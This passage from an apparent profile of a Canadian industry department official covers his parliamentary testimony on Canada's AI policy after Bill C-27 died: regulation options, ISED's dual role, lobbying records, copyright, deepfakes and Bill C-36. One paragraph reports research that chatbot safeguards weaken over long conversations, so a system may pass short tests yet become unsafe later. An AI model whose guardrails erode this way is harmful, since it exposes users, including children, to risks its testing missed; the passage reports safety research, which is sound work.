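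A week later, Lightbound welcomed Chhabra and Angus somewhat apologetically. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* quotes him as saying, "They haven't been asked a lot at the last few meetings," and he had little hope that this one would be different. Members finished a debate on documents from Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund that the Auditor General had criticized over conflicts of interest, before returning to Perkins's change to CPC-9.

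The committee had not reached AIDA by that point and is not known to have done so later. It first had to finish the CPPA and the act creating the tribunal. On 22 May Chhabra had mentioned AIDA only to say that the minister's 300 consultation meetings concerned that part of the bill, which the committee would "come back to later". He was the senior official at several meetings on the bill, but he spent them defending the bill's privacy provisions, so it would be wrong to call him the lead witness on AIDA.

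On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Bill C-27 was still in committee and died, because prorogation ends the session and any government bill that has not passed.

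## What he has told the Senate since the bill died

Chhabra has testified twice about AI to the Senate Standing Committee on Transport and Communications, which was studying the technology's effects on the information and communications sector. At the first hearing, on 25 November 2025, he appeared with Jordan Zed, a senior assistant deputy minister at ISED's AI secretariat. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2025), Chhabra gave an opening statement on copyright and deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that look or sound real.

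He returned on 5 May 2026, this time as the department's lead witness on AI, with Runa Angus and Sébastien Lauzier, an acting director in his branch. Nobody senior to him came, and the Senate committee's *Evidence* (2026) shows that he took most of the questions.

### A general AI law

Senator Dawn Arnold asked him in November whether AIDA's death concerned him. "I'm not concerned that the bill died," he replied. He said the bill was the previous government's proposal and the current government was still assessing whether and how to intervene. He said the options included voluntary measures and technical standards. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that the need for a horizontal law was not "an entirely settled question".

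The answer reveals little about Chhabra's own opinion of AIDA, because an official could hardly express regret in public over the loss of a bill that his minister had not revived. But it was a clear change in the department's position. In its 2023 companion document to the bill, ISED had argued for one law across the whole economy, because many sensitive uses of AI fell outside the remit of any existing sector regulator and people harmed by a biased system might never find out.

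Chhabra did not explain to the senators what had filled these gaps. He listed bodies already dealing with AI in their own fields: the Commissioner of Competition, the banking regulator, Transport Canada for self-driving vehicles and Health Canada for medical devices. None of them supervises an ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI, although employment decisions came first in the government's own list of high-impact uses. The provinces handle most employment law, and Chhabra mentioned other levels of government but did not say whether their rules were adequate.

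He relied more on what had happened abroad. The European Union had passed its AI Act and was already "starting to walk back certain elements of it", while the United Kingdom had left AI largely to the regulators of each sector. The European Commission had proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems only six days earlier, though a delay is weaker evidence against horizontal laws than a repeal would be.

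In May 2026 Chhabra cited the speed of change as a reason to keep watching the market, so that the government would be ready "when the moment is right to take action". François-Philippe Champagne had earlier used the same point to argue for passing a flexible law quickly.

Senator Donna Dasko asked Chhabra whether Europe had over-regulated and stifled innovation. He would not say, and thought that no country had yet found the right strategy. But by then he was willing to say which way Canada was leaning. He told her that its approach was "starting to be more akin to the United Kingdom's" and gave privacy, online harms and transport as examples.

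Chhabra called the British approach "sector-specific". That term fits transport but not privacy, because PIPEDA covers nearly every kind of private firm, as AIDA would have. Canada was updating its general laws one subject at a time, so a horizontal law might still be needed to cover whatever the other laws miss, a possibility he also raised in May.

### ISED's double role

Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne asked Chhabra in November whether ISED had a conflict of interest, because it both promotes and regulates AI. She was thinking particularly of copyright, where she felt the department was listening and looking when rules were needed. His first answer covered the EU, the end of Bill C-27 and the regulators. She said her question was "a bit more direct than that" and asked it again.

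"I don't think we sense a conflict," Chhabra said, but he saw a number of considerations. He said the choice was not between more AI and less. Some uses would bring large economic and social benefits, and others would carry risks. ISED, other departments or other levels of government might be best placed to manage those risks.

Testimony on openparliament.ca shows that INDU had heard the same criticism in February 2024 from a witness who cited a submission by his group, the Centre for Digital Rights. He called AIDA the department's "regulatory blank cheque" and said that ISED was funding the AI projects of people who championed the bill. He argued that even the evidence for AI's benefits came from a single source, Scale AI, which ISED and the Quebec government funded. He didn't want ISED to redraft the bill alone, and he wanted an AI commissioner who answered to Parliament instead of the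 minister.

Chhabra's reply does not meet this objection. He showed that a government can have reasons both to encourage AI and to restrain it, which neither critic had denied. The critics were asking who decides when the two aims conflict, for example when a rule that protects writers would raise costs for a company the department supports. A good answer would have named a safeguard, as Patrick Blanar, a director in Chhabra's branch, had done earlier in the hearing when he told another senator that ISED shares responsibility for copyright with Canadian Heritage. Chhabra's point about other regulators also helps, but only in fields that have a regulator. The critics objected to how the government has assigned these jobs, and neither accused Chhabra of a personal conflict.

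Cohere is an example of the promoting side. The company received $240 million from the federal government towards a $725 million computing project, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation. In August 2025 the government announced a partnership with Cohere to bring AI into public services. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) includes a statement from Joël Lightbound, who had chaired INDU's review of Bill C-27 and was by then the minister responsible for public works and procurement.

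### What the lobbying records show

Cohere and Microsoft Canada each had six contacts with Chhabra, apparently over more than two years, based on dates from Lobbied Canada, an unofficial site. Under the rules in the Registry of Lobbyists' *Recent Monthly Communication Reports* (2024), organizations must report each arranged oral communication with a designated official. An entry is therefore evidence of a contact, but it cannot show whether the official changed any advice as a result.

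The registry names an organization's most senior paid officer on every in-house report, whether or not that person took part. Lobbied Canada has five entries between August 2024 and September 2025 saying that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, "contacted" Chhabra, but Gomez may not have taken part in any of those communications.

One official entry records a communication between Chhabra and the Business Council of Alberta on 5 September 2024. It lists nine subjects, including mining, energy and taxation, but not AI, privacy or copyright.

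Cohere's contact with Chhabra was also a small part of its lobbying. Lobbied Canada's *Aidan Gomez* (2026) lists 121 communications for the company in a single year. It is unsurprising that the official responsible for AI and privacy policy spoke to a leading Canadian AI company. The records do not support a claim that Cohere or Microsoft shaped his testimony.

### Safety research and the voluntary code

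When senators asked about the risks of AI, Chhabra talked mostly about research. The government launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) in 2024 to study those risks with researchers inside and outside government. CAISI belongs to an international network of similar institutes. In July 2025, Canada, Australia and other members published a research agenda on synthetic content, meaning machine-generated text, images and other material. The agenda sets out questions about where the risks lie, how people use such content and how to mark it so that others can tell it from authentic content.

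CAISI also funded an AI Safety Studio at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute. In May Chhabra said that the studio was examining the risks chatbots pose to Canadians, including children, and the psychological effects of long conversations. Some evidence suggested that a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, and Chhabra, wary of anthropomorphizing, said that chatbots could "almost forget the guardrails". If he is right, a system could pass a test of a few short questions and still become unsafe after several hours of conversation.

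Chhabra said the network was testing whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages, including ones with few speakers. He treated this as a safety question separate from the cultural one, since a service should be equally safe in every language.

Miville-Dechêne asked what currently protected children from chatbots. Chhabra answered that larger companies had published information about their safeguards, that chatbots usually refused to explain how to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that some referred distressed users to mental health services. All of these measures were voluntary. He described the mental health measures as still emerging and saw room to work with the industry on standardizing them.

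The Voluntary Code of Conduct on Advanced Generative AI Systems works in the same way. Champagne launched it in September 2023 to give companies common standards until AIDA took effect, and it remained as a policy of its own after the bill died. Its measures for developers include providing free and reliable ways to detect content their systems produce.

By November 2025 it had 46 signatories, from small Canadian organizations to multinationals. Chhabra called the uptake "quite robust" and expected more to join, but he gave no figures on how many signatories had kept their promise. He added that ISED had published a guide in the spring for managers in smaller organizations.

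Anatoliy Gruzd, a Toronto Metropolitan University professor who testified on the next panel that day, was much less satisfied with voluntary measures. He told the senators that major platforms often strip out or fail to display the labels that identify AI content. He wanted Canada to require high-risk AI providers and large platforms to keep and show those labels. In his survey, nearly 80% of Canadians thought AI companies should be responsible when their tools cause harm.

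### Copyright

Chhabra's account of copyright began with a consultation that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew more than 1,000 written submissions. The government asked three questions:

- whether developers may copy protected works to train AI, a practice that lawyers call text and data mining;
- who, if anyone, owns what an AI system produces;
- who is liable when that output infringes someone's copyright.

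He said in May that a consultation on the same themes in about 2021 had received a few dozen replies, and that most respondents thought it was too early to tell. By 2023, participants no longer thought so. Most came from the cultural sector and wanted developers to get consent, give credit and pay for the works they used. Technology companies complained that unclear law could hold back a Canadian AI industry, and some wanted an explicit exception for text and data mining.

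The government has left the training question to the courts for now. Chhabra counted 13 Canadian lawsuits in November and 16 in May, most of them from media publishers, and no Canadian court had yet decided any of them. Copyright law is about copying, so one technical issue is whether a model makes a copy of a work when it learns from it and refers back to that copy. Another issue is whether fair dealing, an exception that allows some unlicensed uses, covers training.

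He warned senators against reading too much into headlines from the United States, where courts had reached conflicting results. He pointed out that in a case against the AI company Anthropic, the liability came from pirated books, not from AI training. He was right about the distinction, but he called the outcome a judgment when the company had settled.

Chhabra cited OpenAI's licensing agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer as signs that AI companies had begun to compete on the quality of their sources. He acknowledged that such deals did not cover the whole market. They offer little to novelists who have no large publisher to negotiate for them.

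In May he told senators that most of the creative community "would prefer that the government not act" while the courts work through the cases. That overstates creators' position. They did want the Copyright Act left alone, mainly because they thought it already entitled them to payment and feared a new exception. But they also wanted help finding out which works AI companies had used, as he said himself a few minutes later. Without that information, a writer may not know she has anyone to sue. The EU requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, and Chhabra said they were struggling to make the summaries detailed enough to be useful.

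### Deepfakes

Chhabra argued in May that existing privacy law covers deepfakes of real people. He said PIPEDA applies because a deepfake that uses someone's personal information is a reflection of that information. A company would need the person's consent and an appropriate purpose.

This is a sensible reading of the law, but the protection is narrow. Angus told the senators at the same hearing that PIPEDA deals with personal information "in commercial contexts". It may apply to a company that sells a face-swapping app, but a student who uses the app to humiliate a classmate is not engaged in commercial activity. The Privacy Commissioner also cannot fine the company or order it to stop.

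Chhabra presented PIPEDA as only part of the answer, alongside tools that included Bill C-16 (a criminal justice bill), research on detecting fakes and a stronger privacy law. When Miville-Dechêne said that telling real from fake was becoming almost impossible, Chhabra agreed that the quality of the fakes was "becoming very good".

### The AI strategy and Bill C-36

Prime Minister Mark Carney and AI Minister Evan Solomon launched the national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The government had consulted a 28-person task force and received about 11,000 public submissions. Chhabra confirmed to senators that officials had used AI to summarize the submissions, under the Treasury Board's rules on automated decisions. In that answer, however, he gave the number of submissions as 28,000.

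He had described the strategy in May as a balance between protection and adoption, and said that success was "not just about a top-line number around adoption". On 15 June, Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he wanted the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and that he expected 250,000 new jobs within five years. He said CAISI's budget would double. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, calculated that the institute would get $50 million of the strategy's $2.3 billion, or about 2%.

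Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois asked Solomon whether he would introduce an AI bill like Part 3 of Bill C-27. Solomon described the strategy's goals but did not answer directly. When Ste-Marie pressed him on oversight, Solomon pointed to two other bills. One, on social media, would restrict access for children under 16 and require chatbots to be safe for children. The other was Bill C-36, the privacy bill he had introduced that day.

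Bill C-36 would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA, according to Eloïse Gratton's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). Solomon said the bill would let people have deepfakes of themselves deleted and would require transparency when an algorithm makes a decision about someone's job or mortgage. These measures resemble the CPPA's, and Angus had told senators six weeks earlier that the reform would build on Bill C-27. As Solomon described them, neither bill would restore AIDA's general duty to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems.

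The privacy bill has also revived the argument over ISED's double role. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce the bill, as Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* explains. The digital rights group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) that this would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a body that reports to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Miville-Dechêne's question would be harder to deflect if the same minister promoted AI and oversaw the privacy regulator.

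The bill had not been debated at second reading by late July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026). In September, Rijo expected the fall session to decide its fate (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). INDU finished its hearings on AI in June, and Giuliani (2026) reported that the committee planned to publish its findings in the fall.

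Chhabra's latest known testimony was on 5 May. Lobbied Canada still listed him as director general when it recorded a contact with him on 31 July 2026. Whether he still held the post in December is unconfirmed.
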